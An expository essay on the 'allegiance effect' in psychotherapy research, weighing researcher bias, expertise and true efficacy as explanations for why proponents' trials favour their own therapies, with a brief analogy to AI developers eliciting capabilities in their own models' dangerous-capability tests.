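# Allegiance or expertise: why proponents get better results, in psychotherapy trials and in AI developers' tests of their own models

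## Proponents' better results and the explanations offered for them

When researchers compare two psychotherapies, the one they favour tends to do better. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, counted eight earlier reviews that had found this pattern, and found it again in a new set of 29 comparisons. Psychologists use the term "researcher allegiance" for a researcher's belief in, or attachment to, one of the treatments under study. Someone who invented a therapy has this allegiance almost by definition, and someone who trained in the therapy, teaches it, or has come to think it the better one may have it too.

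Much of the literature uses the term "allegiance effect". Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, thought the term something of a misnomer because it suggests that the researchers' attachment biased the results, which nobody had established. They were commenting on a similar finding about tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and regarded the pattern as "a phenomenon in need of explanation". "Allegiance association" is a more neutral name for the observed tendency of trials to favour the treatment their researchers prefer, whatever the cause.

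### What a psychotherapy trial measures

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. If one group ends up better off, the researchers can attribute the difference to what happened after the assignment.

Reviewers usually express the difference between two groups' outcomes as an effect size, most often in standard deviations, so that they can compare trials that used different questionnaires. Suppose two groups of depressed patients both start at 30 points on a symptom scale, with a standard deviation of 8. After treatment the first group averages 16 points and the second 20. The first group has improved by 14/8 = 1.75 standard deviations and the second by 10/8 = 1.25, so the effect size is 0.5 in favour of the first treatment. *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* (Falkenström, Markowitz and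 colleagues, 2013) computed its effect sizes in essentially this way, with a correction for small samples.

Drug trials have a further safeguard. The real pill and the dummy look alike, so neither patient nor doctor knows who is taking which, and their hopes cannot favour one group. Psychotherapy trials lack this safeguard because therapists must know which treatment they are delivering, as the 2026 trial protocol *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* points out. Patients generally know too, since the treatment consists largely of conversation. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (2018) adds that a convincing dummy therapy would need a warm practitioner, a plausible rationale and expressions of hope, but none of the techniques under test. Researchers seldom manage this. They can hire an interviewer who does not know which treatment a patient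 had, but that protects only the measurement from bias. Randomisation evens out differences between the groups of patients, but it leaves the therapists, their training and their enthusiasm as the researchers arranged them.

### How reviewers rate allegiance

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so reviewers have used three substitutes. The most common is the text of the published trial. Falkenström and colleagues scored each treatment from 0 to 3 on criteria adapted from an earlier review. A treatment scores 0 if the paper only mentions that the trial includes it, 1 if the paper describes earlier results as mixed, and 2 if it cites evidence that the treatment works and gives a short rationale. Signs of strong allegiance, worth 3, include a citation of research showing the treatment's superiority to another, a specific hypothesis about why it should win, and a description of at least ten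 lines. A treatment automatically scores 3 if one of the paper's authors developed it. The reviewers then subtract the lowest score in the trial from every score, so treatments scoring 3, 3 and 1 get relative scores of 2, 2 and 0. A team equally devoted to both treatments in a trial therefore counts as having no preference between them.

*Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou, 2015) scores allegiance from 0 to 5, giving more weight to what the researchers did. The top score is for a programme developer (the person or team that created a therapy or social programme) who also trained or supervised the trial's therapists. Of 1,198 trials, 793 scored above zero. That share is probably too high, because the sample came from reviews that each contained at least one such trial, and describing one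 treatment more fully was enough to score 1. Only 25 of the 793 papers disclosed the allegiance.

Luborsky's team added the other two proxies for allegiance, which were ratings by colleagues who knew the researcher well and ratings by the researchers themselves. These two ratings agreed only moderately, so they may not measure the same thing.

The text-based scales measure skill and a treatment's past success as well as researchers' preferences. A researcher who cites evidence that a therapy works gets a higher allegiance score, even if the evidence is sound. On the scale from 0 to 5, a team that shows no advocacy still scores 2 if it gave one treatment better trained or more experienced therapists. A correlation between allegiance scores and results therefore doesn't show which of these factors produced it.

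### How large the association is

The 29 comparisons differed in how strongly they favoured one treatment over another. Luborsky and colleagues reported that their three ratings of researchers' allegiances together explained 69% of this variance, a share that few predictors in psychology reach.

Later work found a much lower figure. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled 30 meta-analyses (a meta-analysis combines the results of many trials statistically) and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome, which they called moderate. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variance explained, about 7%.

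Some of this tenfold difference comes from squaring the correlations. The square root of 0.69 is about 0.83, which is roughly three times the newer correlation of 0.262. If allegiance and results both follow bell curves, then out of 100 trials with above-average allegiance, about 81 would also have above-average results at a correlation of 0.83, about 58 at 0.262, and 50 if there were no correlation.

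A threefold difference still needs explaining. Luborsky and colleagues combined three ratings, which can capture more of a researcher's attachment than any one of them. A combination can also fit noise, but three meaningless ratings in an ordinary regression on 29 comparisons would explain about 11% of the variance by chance, which could account for only a small part of the 69%. Timing may matter more. The reviewers gathered the ratings after the trials had taken place. A researcher whose therapy has just won may report more faith in it than before the trial, and colleagues who rate that researcher probably know the result too. However, Munder and colleagues found that the association held up across different ways of assessing allegiance, so the choice of rating is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 29 comparisons were probably also an extreme sample, of the kind that pooling 30 meta-analyses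 averages out. The pooled figure is the better estimate of the association's typical size.

Research on allegiance may be subject to the same bias. The size of the association between researchers' allegiance and their results varied with the reviewers' own attachment to the idea that allegiance biases results.

A second paper from the Dragioti group, *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015), also found a modest association. It compared trials with and without an allegiant author across 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials, in which the comparison treatment was typically a waiting list, usual care or a placebo. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), but in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the allegiant trials had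 the less favourable results. The tendency therefore holds on average but is a poor guide to any single trial. More recently, Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper (2026) reported a role for researcher allegiance in child and adolescent trials of systemic therapy, which works with a patient's family and other relationships.

### Bias, expertise or true efficacy

According to the bias explanation, researchers' preference for a therapy distorts how they design, conduct, analyse or report a trial, so the published result overstates how much the treatment helped patients. They might compare their therapy with a weak alternative, or not publish a disappointing trial. They need not be dishonest. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a 2025 review of humanistic therapies, treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's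 own ideas, at some cost to objectivity.

The expertise explanation takes proponents' better results at face value. Proponents deliver their own method better, so their patients improve more. In *What is the investigator allegiance effect and what should we do about it?*, a reply to Luborsky and colleagues, Thase (1999) argued that allegiance is mostly a stand-in for two other things: the team's expertise with a new therapy, and a comparison treatment that is less credible and less carefully delivered. He expected the association between allegiance and results to be larger while a therapy is new and tested against makeshift comparison treatments, and to fade once the comparison is a credible treatment delivered by professionals. His account therefore combines the expertise explanation with a different one, since a weak comparison treatment makes the preferred therapy look better without helping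 any patients. Lilienfeld and Jones made a similar argument about psychological tests, whose developers may score answers more accurately and be better at spotting confounding variables when they design studies.

According to the true-efficacy explanation, researchers come to prefer the treatment that works better, so their preference follows from the results rather than causing them. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) present this as the rival to the bias explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* For example, a clinician might read the earlier trials, try both methods, see more patients recover with one of them, and become its advocate. When the clinician's own trial then favours that method, the allegiance has predicted the result without influencing it.

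Whether to correct trial results for researchers' allegiance depends on which explanation is right. Luborsky, Rosenthal and colleagues (2002), in *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well*, found that the already small differences between therapies tended to shrink further after this correction. Winter (2010), in the editorial *Allegiance revisited*, wrote that apparent differences may almost disappear, though he noted that the extent of the association between allegiance and outcome remains in dispute. The correction removes an error if proponents' results are biased, but if proponents are more skilful or have picked the better treatment, it removes a real difference and makes a good therapy look no better than its rivals. Berman and Reich (2010), in *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research*, therefore insisted on distinguishing a potential confound from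 a proven cause.

In the trials that Dragioti and colleagues analysed, the association was strongest where a programme developer had also trained or supervised the therapists. The odds ratio there was 2.39 times as large as in trials without allegiance, although only six meta-analyses allowed the comparison and the interval ran from 1.15 to 4.99. This finding fits the bias and expertise explanations equally well, because the programme developer has the most to lose from a bad result and also knows the therapy as well as anyone.

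### The gap as a sum

It helps to write the disagreement as arithmetic. Take the average effect size in trials run by proponents and subtract the average in trials run by outsiders, over enough trials that chance roughly cancels. Then, to a first approximation:

**gap = difference in skill + difference in bias + difference in true efficacy**

The difference in skill is the extra improvement that patients gain because proponents deliver the treatment better. The difference in bias is the amount by which proponents' trials overstate their patients' improvement, minus the amount by which outsiders' trials do. Some outsiders favor the rival therapy, and their trials understate the benefit, which widens the gap just as exaggeration by proponents does. The difference in true efficacy arises because researchers choose which treatments to champion, so the treatments that proponents test may be better,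 on average, than those that outsiders test, even when delivered with equal skill. If both groups test the same therapy against the same rival on similar patients, the difference in true efficacy disappears and the other two remain.

Suppose proponents report an average effect size of 0.60 and outsiders report 0.30. For simplicity, assume also that the outsiders' figure is unbiased and that therapists in an ordinary clinic are about as skilled as the outsiders' therapists. Any of the following splits between bias and skill could then explain the 0.30 gap.

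| Difference in skill | Difference in bias | Difference in true efficacy | What proponents' patients really gained | What the proponents' treatment would achieve in an ordinary clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The difference in bias can be negative, as in the last row. Proponents who expect suspicion might choose an unusually strong comparison treatment or count every doubtful case against their own treatment, and their trials would then understate a large advantage in skill.

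One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so more trials that only confirm the gap of 0.30 will not show which row is correct. Whether skill or bias accounts for the whole gap, a clinic that adopts the therapy without the proponents' training should expect a benefit of 0.30, half of what the proponents reported. If the cause is skill, the proponents reported their patients' progress correctly, and training the clinic's staff to their standard should close the gap. If it is bias, that training would gain the clinic nothing. Separating the terms requires another measurement, such as how well the therapists delivered each treatment.

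A version of this problem arises when companies that develop AI models test them before release. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The score depends partly on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. A developer may know best how to get a high score from its own model, much as a proponent knows a therapy. But the developer may prefer a low score on these tests, so its skill and its interest can favor opposite results.

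## How expertise could raise a proponent's results

In 1999, the psychologist Steven Hollon described allegiance as an expression of interest and expertise in one treatment and of neither in the alternative, as Maddox and Berle (2024) report in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*. If he is right, allegiant teams' expertise may be enough to explain their better results, without bias.

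In *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (2009), Leykin and DeRubeis distinguished an association between allegiance and results from bias, and warned reviewers against statistically "correcting" for allegiance.

### Where the skill would come from

An expert team's advantage begins before treatment, when it chooses and trains its therapists. McLeod (2009), as summarised by Maddox and Berle, suggested that allegiant investigators train therapists more effectively, that their therapists are keener to learn, and that some investigators choose highly motivated therapists. A programme developer may also have taught many of the candidates and know which of them are good.

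Training matters because a manual can list techniques without showing when and how to use them. In cognitive therapy, the therapist helps a depressed patient notice gloomy beliefs and test them against the evidence. A therapist who follows the manual but clumsily examines the belief "I ruin everything" will seem to be arguing with the patient. Someone who has examined such beliefs with patients hundreds of times can show a trainee how to avoid this.

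During the trial, a supervisor typically listens to recorded sessions every week or so and discusses them with the therapist. Therapists tend to drift back to old habits, such as letting a session turn into a sympathetic chat about the week, and a supervisor who knows the method well will notice sooner. Hard cases also require knowing which parts of the manual can be adapted. *Treatment adherence* presents evidence that variation in a therapist's adherence over one patient's treatment may be related to the outcome, so following the manual rigidly is not necessarily best.

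Proponents' enthusiasm for a therapy, which critics treat as a source of bias, may also help them deliver it more skillfully. Miggiels, ten Klooster and colleagues (2021) note in *The D*Phase-study* that the few experiments on this question may indicate that therapists deliver a treatment better when they have confidence in it. In *How to use the allegiance effect to maximize competence and therapeutic outcomes*, Shaw (1999) called allegiance's influence on results the "Mecca effect" and, as his title suggests, wanted to put it to use.

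### Does skill change outcomes?

All of this assumes that patients of more skilful therapists do better. Researchers test this by having trained raters score recorded sessions for adherence (whether the therapist used the prescribed techniques) and competence (how well the therapist used them). Together these make up treatment integrity.

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) pooled 32 samples and found that outcome had an average correlation of 0.02 with therapists' adherence and 0.07 with their competence. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The result deserves some extra weight because it went against the position of DeRubeis, a prominent defender of the expertise explanation.

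Later figures show a stronger link between competence and outcome. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies. Adherence still had no clear association with outcome, but in their main analysis of competence, covering 27 studies and 4,082 patients, the correlation was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26). They suggest that older studies measured skill badly, sometimes by just counting particular things the therapist did. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues of seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which found a correlation between competence and outcome of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. For children, by contrast, Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship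 between adherence, competence and outcome*, found a correlation of about 0.10 for adherence and no significant correlation for competence, on which they had only nine studies.

A correlation of 0.17 means, roughly, that if one therapist is a standard deviation more competent than another, the first therapist's patients end up 0.17 standard deviations better off. The table shows how much more competent proponents' therapists would have to be for skill alone to explain a gap of 0.30 between proponents' and outsiders' trials, assuming that the correlation reflects cause and effect and that the relation is linear.

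| Meta-analysis | Correlation between competence and outcome | Advantage in competence needed, in standard deviations | Share of outsiders' therapists whom the proponents' average therapist would surpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, various therapies | 0.07 | 4.3 | over 99.9% |
| Power and colleagues, various therapies | 0.17 | 1.8 | 96% |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, CBT | 0.24 | 1.3 | 89% |
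| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, CBT for depression | 0.38 | 0.8 | 79% |

A team that wrote the manual could plausibly outperform a team that learned from it by 0.8 standard deviations, but it could not do so by 4.3.

These correlations may understate the effect of skill, because investigators choose capable therapists and train them to a standard, which leaves little variation in skill to correlate with outcomes. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, therapists' average competence scores ranged from 3.44 to 5.25, all above the 3.0 threshold for adequate work. Such data can't show how patients fare with a therapist who scores 2. If therapists in ordinary practice vary twice as much as those in trials, an advantage of 1.8 standard deviations among trial therapists is only 0.9 among ordinary ones. Power and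 colleagues also think the association could be stronger in routine care.

However, the narrow range of skill within trials gives the expertise explanation only limited help, because outsiders also select and train their therapists. If everyone in the outsiders' trials is competent too, proponents have less room to be better. The argument works only if skill varies little within each trial but a good deal between the teams that run the trials. That is possible, since the same people usually train all the therapists in a trial, but correlations computed within trials cannot confirm it.

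Competence ratings are also noisy. A therapist looks more competent with a cooperative patient than with a hostile one, so raters need several sessions to judge competence reliably, as *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* points out. In the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, raters assessed about a third of the sessions on average. If half the variation in competence scores were noise, an observed correlation of 0.17 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.24.

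The patient's influence on ratings can raise the correlation as well as lower it. DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, warn that patients who are bound to get better may also form good relationships with their therapists, so the relationship may not be the cause of their improvement. Such patients probably make their therapists look skilful too. One check is whether competence predicts later improvement. In a study of cognitive therapy cited in *Cognitive and Behavior Therapy in the Treatment and Prevention of Depression* (2011), it predicted the subsequent change in symptoms from session to session.

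Power and colleagues separately analysed seven studies, with 517 patients, whose statistical models took account of which therapist had treated which patient. In these studies, the correlation between competence and outcome was only 0.03. This is weaker evidence against the premise than it appears, because such models control for differences between therapists, and an expert team's advantage is supposed to be a lasting difference of that kind. The confidence interval, from −0.15 to 0.21, also includes the main estimate of 0.17.

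The relation between competence and outcomes may also not be linear. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation and guided self-help* cites a study by Branson and colleagues in which outcomes did not improve steadily with competence, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. A proponent who can recruit from the top tenth would have an advantage that mostly doesn't show up in a correlation across all therapists.

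Two reviews, taken together, are harder to reconcile with the expertise explanation. Power and colleagues found that competence was most strongly associated with outcome in cognitive therapy, and negatively associated with it in emotion-focused therapy. If skill produced the allegiance association, that association should be especially strong in cognitive and behavioural treatments. Dragioti and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In CBT, the odds ratio in favour of the therapy was only 1.07 times as large in allegiant trials as in others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.34). For a mixed group of other therapies, excluding supportive therapy and counselling, it was 2.35 times as large (1.10 to 4.99). However, that group contained only five meta-analyses, and good training in CBT may be so widespread that outsiders deliver it as well as proponents do.

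### Two disputed depression trials

The best evidence that expertise matters is a trial by DeRubeis and colleagues, *Cognitive therapy vs medications in the treatment of moderate to severe depression* (2005). They randomised 240 outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University: 120 to medication, 60 to cognitive therapy and 60 to a placebo pill. After 8 weeks, 50% of the medication group had responded, against 43% of the cognitive therapy group and 25% of the placebo group. After 16 weeks, the response rate was 58% for both medication and cognitive therapy.

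Although the two treatments tied overall, medication did significantly better than cognitive therapy at Vanderbilt, while at Penn the two did not differ significantly. The investigators thought that differences between the sites in the kinds of patients and in the cognitive therapists' experience had contributed. They concluded that cognitive therapy can work as well as medication, but perhaps only with highly experienced or expert therapists.

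The 2011 article, by one of the trial's investigators, adds that the Vanderbilt therapists were less experienced. They needed extra training and supervision during the trial before their patients did as well as Penn's. This is stronger evidence than the contrast between sites, because the clinic stayed the same while the therapists' skill rose. But nobody randomised the timing of the extra training, and the mix of patients may also have changed.

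Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy at Penn, so the staff there may have been more attached to the therapy as well as more skilled at it, and bias could explain the site difference. But the two sites shared a protocol and a published report, so many kinds of bias would have affected both alike. Only a local bias, such as in how interviewers at one site rated patients, could have favoured cognitive therapy more at Penn. The site difference is therefore better evidence for skill than the usual gap between proponents' and outsiders' trials.

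A trial in Seattle fits the same account. According to the 2011 article, the trial's cognitive therapists began with no more expertise than Vanderbilt's and received no extra training during it. Among the more severely depressed patients, cognitive therapy did not beat a placebo, but medication did, and so did behavioural activation, a simpler therapy that gets patients to resume rewarding activities.

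The argument over delivery had started with an earlier and more famous trial, the Treatment of Depression Collaborative Research Program of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). It compared CBT, interpersonal psychotherapy (which works on the patient's relationships), the antidepressant imipramine and a placebo pill at three sites. Data collection ended in 1984. Among the more severely depressed patients, imipramine and interpersonal psychotherapy beat the placebo, but CBT did not. The result strongly influenced professional opinion, and the American Psychiatric Association's guidelines came to suggest medication for severe depression.

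Jacobson and Hollon saw "reasons to doubt that CBT was adequately implemented in all three sites" (quoted in Klein, 1996). At one site, patients who received CBT had done about as well as those on imipramine, and Jacobson and Hollon wanted the investigators to look into the difference between sites. In *Preventing Hung Juries About Therapy Studies*, Klein replied that he and Ross had already used four outcome measures to test whether the treatments' relative results differed between sites, and had found no significant interaction. He saw no more reason to doubt the delivery of CBT than that of the medication, and one of the trial's investigators had publicly described the medication's delivery as less than optimal.

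Klein's statistical point is weaker than it looks because the groups were small. Dividing 239 patients among three sites and four treatments leaves about 20 in each group. The difference between CBT and imipramine would have to vary by about 0.9 standard deviations from one site to another for the variation to be significant, or somewhat less after adjusting for patients' initial symptoms. His test would usually have missed a variation of 0.5 standard deviations.

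Klein's point about the order of events was stronger. The investigators had not disclosed which site was which, so outside analysts had no basis for predicting where CBT would do well. The 2011 article reports that CBT matched medication at the site with prior CBT experience, although the differences between sites were not significant. The expertise explanation predicts this result, but the experienced site would have come out best about one time in three even if experience made no difference.

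A proponent disappointed by a trial's results can always blame poor delivery of the therapy. Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) quote a critic of a marital therapy trial who complained that the therapists had practised behavioural therapy with too little attention to "nonspecifics", the elements that therapies share. Even the NIMH trial, which they considered the most expensive and thorough ever conducted, drew similar complaints. Klein asked for an analysis of treatment integrity to settle that dispute, but it was still missing more than a decade after the last patient had finished.

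### Expertise in one treatment but not in its rival

Hollon's definition of allegiance also covers researchers' lack of interest and expertise in the alternative. This matters because researchers can get the same trial result by being good at their own method or by delivering the rival badly.

Suppose that therapies A and B each improve patients by 1.0 standard deviation when delivered by experts and by 0.7 when delivered by inexperienced therapists. A's proponents run a trial, deliver A expertly and B inexpertly, and find A better by 0.3. B's proponents run their own trial and find B better by 0.3. Both teams report honestly, but either trial is misleading as a comparison of the therapies themselves, because A and B would tie if delivered with equal skill. The proponents' skill with their own therapy benefits their patients, while their inexperience with the rival only makes their own therapy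 look better. The effect of that inexperience should therefore be counted as bias, even though neither team meant to weaken the rival.

Therapists can be better trained in one treatment than in the other without anyone noticing. Maddox and Berle suggest that a team that trains its therapists more thoroughly in one approach may be assuming that quality control matters less for the comparison treatment. A team can also choose a strong comparison treatment and then supervise it half-heartedly, which is a less obvious form of bias than deliberately choosing a weak one.

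The early trials of cognitive therapy against medication invited this suspicion because advocates of cognitive therapy ran most of them. Critics could ask whether the patients on medication had received adequate drug treatment. Klein set these trials aside because they had no placebo group. A drug that beats a placebo in the same trial must have been given well enough to work, and to patients who could respond to it. Without a placebo group, a tie between drug and therapy may only mean that the drug did not work in that trial. There is no equally simple check for a rival psychotherapy, but independent raters can score recordings from both groups.

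Unequal expertise also complicates statistical correction for allegiance. The correction estimates what a team with no preference would have found, but such a team might be expert in both treatments or in neither, and the two kinds of team could get opposite results. Suppose cognitive therapy improves patients by 1.0 standard deviation in expert hands and 0.6 in inexperienced ones, while behavioural activation, which should be easier to master according to the 2011 article, improves them by 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. Experts in both would find cognitive therapy better by 0.1, and beginners in both would find it worse by 0.2. The corrected figure blends the two results and may not describe any actual team. Leykin and DeRubeis were therefore right to distrust it, but that doesn't make the uncorrected figure a fair comparison.

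A better remedy is to put an expert in charge of each treatment. Klein describes a trial comparing the antidepressant phenelzine with cognitive-behavioural group therapy, run jointly by a centre specialising in drugs and one specialising in CBT. Preliminary analyses showed no site effects for either treatment. Klein thought this was probably because the leading drug and therapy researchers had each supervised their own treatment at both sites. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) also found no sign that results depended on the site when investigators with different allegiances collaborated. If Klein is right, experts can pass on their skill to other sites by supervising treatment there.

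### Experts and ordinary clinics

A trial that correctly measures what experts achieve may still mislead a clinic that has no experts. The 2011 article remarks that few treatments prove as effective as they seemed in the first trials at their centres of origin. Its advice on severe depression depends on whether the patient can see an expert cognitive therapist. If so, cognitive therapy may be preferable, because its benefits last after treatment ends and it has no drug side effects. Otherwise, medication is likely to be the better choice, because a drug makes up for many of the prescriber's shortcomings.

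How far a clinic's results fall short of the proponents' depends partly on where the proponents' advantage came from. A clinic can buy training and supervision, and the Vanderbilt therapists' improvement suggests that these can work. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* also reports that competence improves with training and that most therapists pass a competence threshold afterwards. Selection is harder to copy. If the proponents did well by recruiting from the top tenth of therapists, most clinics will have to recruit from the rest.

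The loss also depends on the patients. The 2011 article argues that people with milder depression respond to almost any reasonable treatment, and that less expert cognitive therapists struggle mainly with severe and complicated cases. If so, a clinic that treats mostly mild depression could adopt cognitive therapy with moderately trained staff and lose little, while a hospital clinic that sees the hardest cases would lose much more.

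Collyer and colleagues note that when a therapy does worse outside research settings, its proponents can argue that the treatment is sound but therapists there deliver it unevenly. They may be right, but a health service that pays for the therapy needs to know what expert delivery would cost and whether its staff can reach that standard. It can test the proponents' claim by rating its therapists' competence before looking at their patients' results. If the therapists meet the proponents' standard and patients similar to those in the research still do worse, poor delivery is no longer a good explanation.

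### The same question in psychological testing

Psychological tests raise a similar problem. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008) found that tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend tend to look more accurate in studies by the tools' own authors. Lilienfeld and Jones suggest that, besides being more skilled, these authors may take more trouble with their test, for example by working harder to stop raters' standards from drifting during a study, which would make the scores more consistent. Blair's team looked for differences in the quality of the studies' methods, but such differences are hard to exclude. If skill explains the result, a court that uses the tool should expect the accuracy that its own assessors achieve, which may be lower than in the authors' studies.

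Lilienfeld and Jones propose looking for the cause of test authors' better results by comparing tests that demand different amounts of skill. The Rorschach inkblot test requires the examiner to probe, record and interpret what a person sees in the blots, while an actuarial tool combines fixed items, such as the number of past convictions, according to a set rule. If the test authors' advantage is larger for tests that leave more to the examiner's judgement, it probably arises when people give and score the test. If it isn't, the analysis or reporting of the data is the more likely source.

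If proponents had a larger advantage on tests that require more judgement, the cause could be either skill or wishful scoring, since judgement leaves room for both. A smaller advantage on those tests would be more informative because it would count against both explanations. Blair's team found their association in actuarial tools, which give examiners little discretion. Skill in giving the test is therefore probably not the whole explanation there, although the tools' authors may still design better studies.

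## How a researcher's preference could raise the results

Randomisation decides which patient gets which treatment, but the researcher makes most of the other choices in a trial. Cuijpers and Cristea (2015), in *How to prove that your therapy is effective*, turned these choices into a mock guideline for someone who has practised a new therapy for years and is already sure that it works. The guideline recommends raising participants' hopes, keeping the sample small, comparing the therapy with a waiting list rather than an existing treatment and, if all that fails, not publishing. Sincere researchers can make every one of these choices, because someone who is sure of a therapy will see little harm in a design that gives it a good chance of showing an effect.

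### The comparison treatment

An effect size measures the difference between the treated group and the comparison group, so it rises if the comparison group does worse. The cheapest comparison group to run is a waiting list, whose patients get the therapy after the trial. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, analysed 333 trials and found an average effect size of 0.95 against waiting lists but 0.63 against usual care. The gap remained after adjustment for other differences between the two sets of trials. Most of it came from the control groups, as patients in usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations during the trial and patients on waiting lists by only 0.37, perhaps because people who expect treatment soon put off changing anything.

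A researcher who picks a waiting list can therefore expect an effect size about 0.3 higher without treating anyone better. The researcher need not intend to mislead, since a waiting list costs little and everyone eventually gets the therapy. However, these figures combine trials run by proponents and outsiders. The choice of comparison adds to the allegiance association only if allegiant researchers choose weak comparisons more often than outsiders do. If both groups use waiting lists equally often, their results rise equally and the gap stays the same.

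"Usual care" can also mean different things. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* (Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast, 2016) describes two trials for borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. The first trial of mentalization-based treatment compared it with psychiatric care that included no formal psychotherapy. In the first trial of dialectical behaviour therapy, the control patients could choose from a set of referrals, and 16 of the 22 entered individual therapy. The mentalization researchers said openly that they only wanted to control for spontaneous recovery, but a reader told that the new therapy beat "treatment as usual" may think it beat another therapy.

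When the comparison is another psychotherapy, the researcher decides how complete a version the patients get. Wampold and colleagues call a treatment "bona fide" if it has a psychological rationale, if books or manuals describe it, and if trained therapists who believe in it deliver it. Trials often test humanistic therapies in versions that fall short of this standard, and the researchers often favour the other treatment, according to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* A team may reduce a supportive therapy to sympathetic listening for a good scientific reason, to find out what the techniques of its own treatment add. If its treatment wins, the trial shows that those techniques add something to sympathetic listening, but not that they beat supportive therapy as its advocates would practise it.

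### The therapists

Therapists also have preferences, and a therapist's belief that one of the treatments works better is called therapist allegiance. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) discuss it as one of the biases that may make findings in psychotherapy research hard to replicate. A researcher who recruits therapists from a clinic in the same building will probably get ones who share the researcher's view, even without looking for them. These therapists are likely to convey hope when delivering the favoured treatment and doubt when delivering the other, which raises the first group's results and lowers the second's.

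Falkenström and colleagues quote from a trial of CBT against supportive therapy for chronic post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The same therapists, all oriented towards CBT, delivered both treatments. The investigators conceded that in the supportive group "the therapists were requested to use methods they judged as noneffective".

Checks on treatment integrity may miss this problem, because a therapist can follow every instruction in the manual and still sound unconvinced. Of the 39 trials that Falkenström and colleagues reviewed, 27 reported a formal analysis of adherence, and only one of those found anything wrong.

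The choice of therapists can affect the results regardless of their enthusiasm. Lundh's team cites a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists accounted for 5% of the variation in outcomes. The standard deviation of therapists' effects is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations of patients' outcomes. A researcher who assigned the favoured treatment to therapists one standard deviation better than average, and the rival treatment to average therapists, would add about 0.22 to the effect size.

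The researcher also decides how much treatment and training each group gets. Of the same 39 trials, 33 gave both treatments in equal doses. In the other six, the researchers' favoured treatment always got the larger dose, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the direction were random. A proponent might argue that the therapy needs the extra sessions. Their effect may also be small, because Lundh and colleagues report only a weak relation between dose and outcome, which flattens as sessions accumulate. Five trials reported more training in the favoured treatment and five reported more experience with it. These numbers could be too low, since about two-thirds of the papers gave no information on either point.

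### Outcome measures and analysis

A trial of a depression treatment might measure symptoms by interview and by questionnaire, along with anxiety, daily functioning and quality of life. The researchers then decide which results to report. Lilienfeld and Jones suspect that selective reporting contributes substantially to the association between allegiance and results. They cite Chan and Altman's (2005) study of medical trials, in which about 20% of outcome measures went unreported. The unreported measures were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among researchers who insisted that they had reported everything, 32% had described in their methods section at least one measure that never appeared in their results.

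Reporting only the most favourable of several measures can inflate a therapy's results. Suppose two therapies are equally good, each group has 50 patients, and the researchers use five measures that correlate at 0.5 with one another. Chance alone makes the effect size on each measure vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the researchers report only the measure on which their preferred therapy did best, the effect size they publish will average about 0.16 instead of zero. With 25 patients in each group, the average rises to about 0.23, so the mock guideline's advice to keep samples small would help researchers who want a positive result.

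Selective reporting can also happen in good faith. Journals limit space, and a researcher may sincerely judge that one questionnaire worked badly. But researchers are more likely to doubt a questionnaire when its result is disappointing. Four of the trials that Falkenström and colleagues reviewed gave no usable figures for 14 of their 27 measures because the differences were not significant, so the reviewers had to enter those differences as zero.

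The analysis involves further choices, such as whether to exclude extreme scores, how to fill in missing data, and whether to report results for everyone or for subgroups. Often there is no rule for making these choices, so a researcher can unknowingly lean towards the option that favours the expected result each time.

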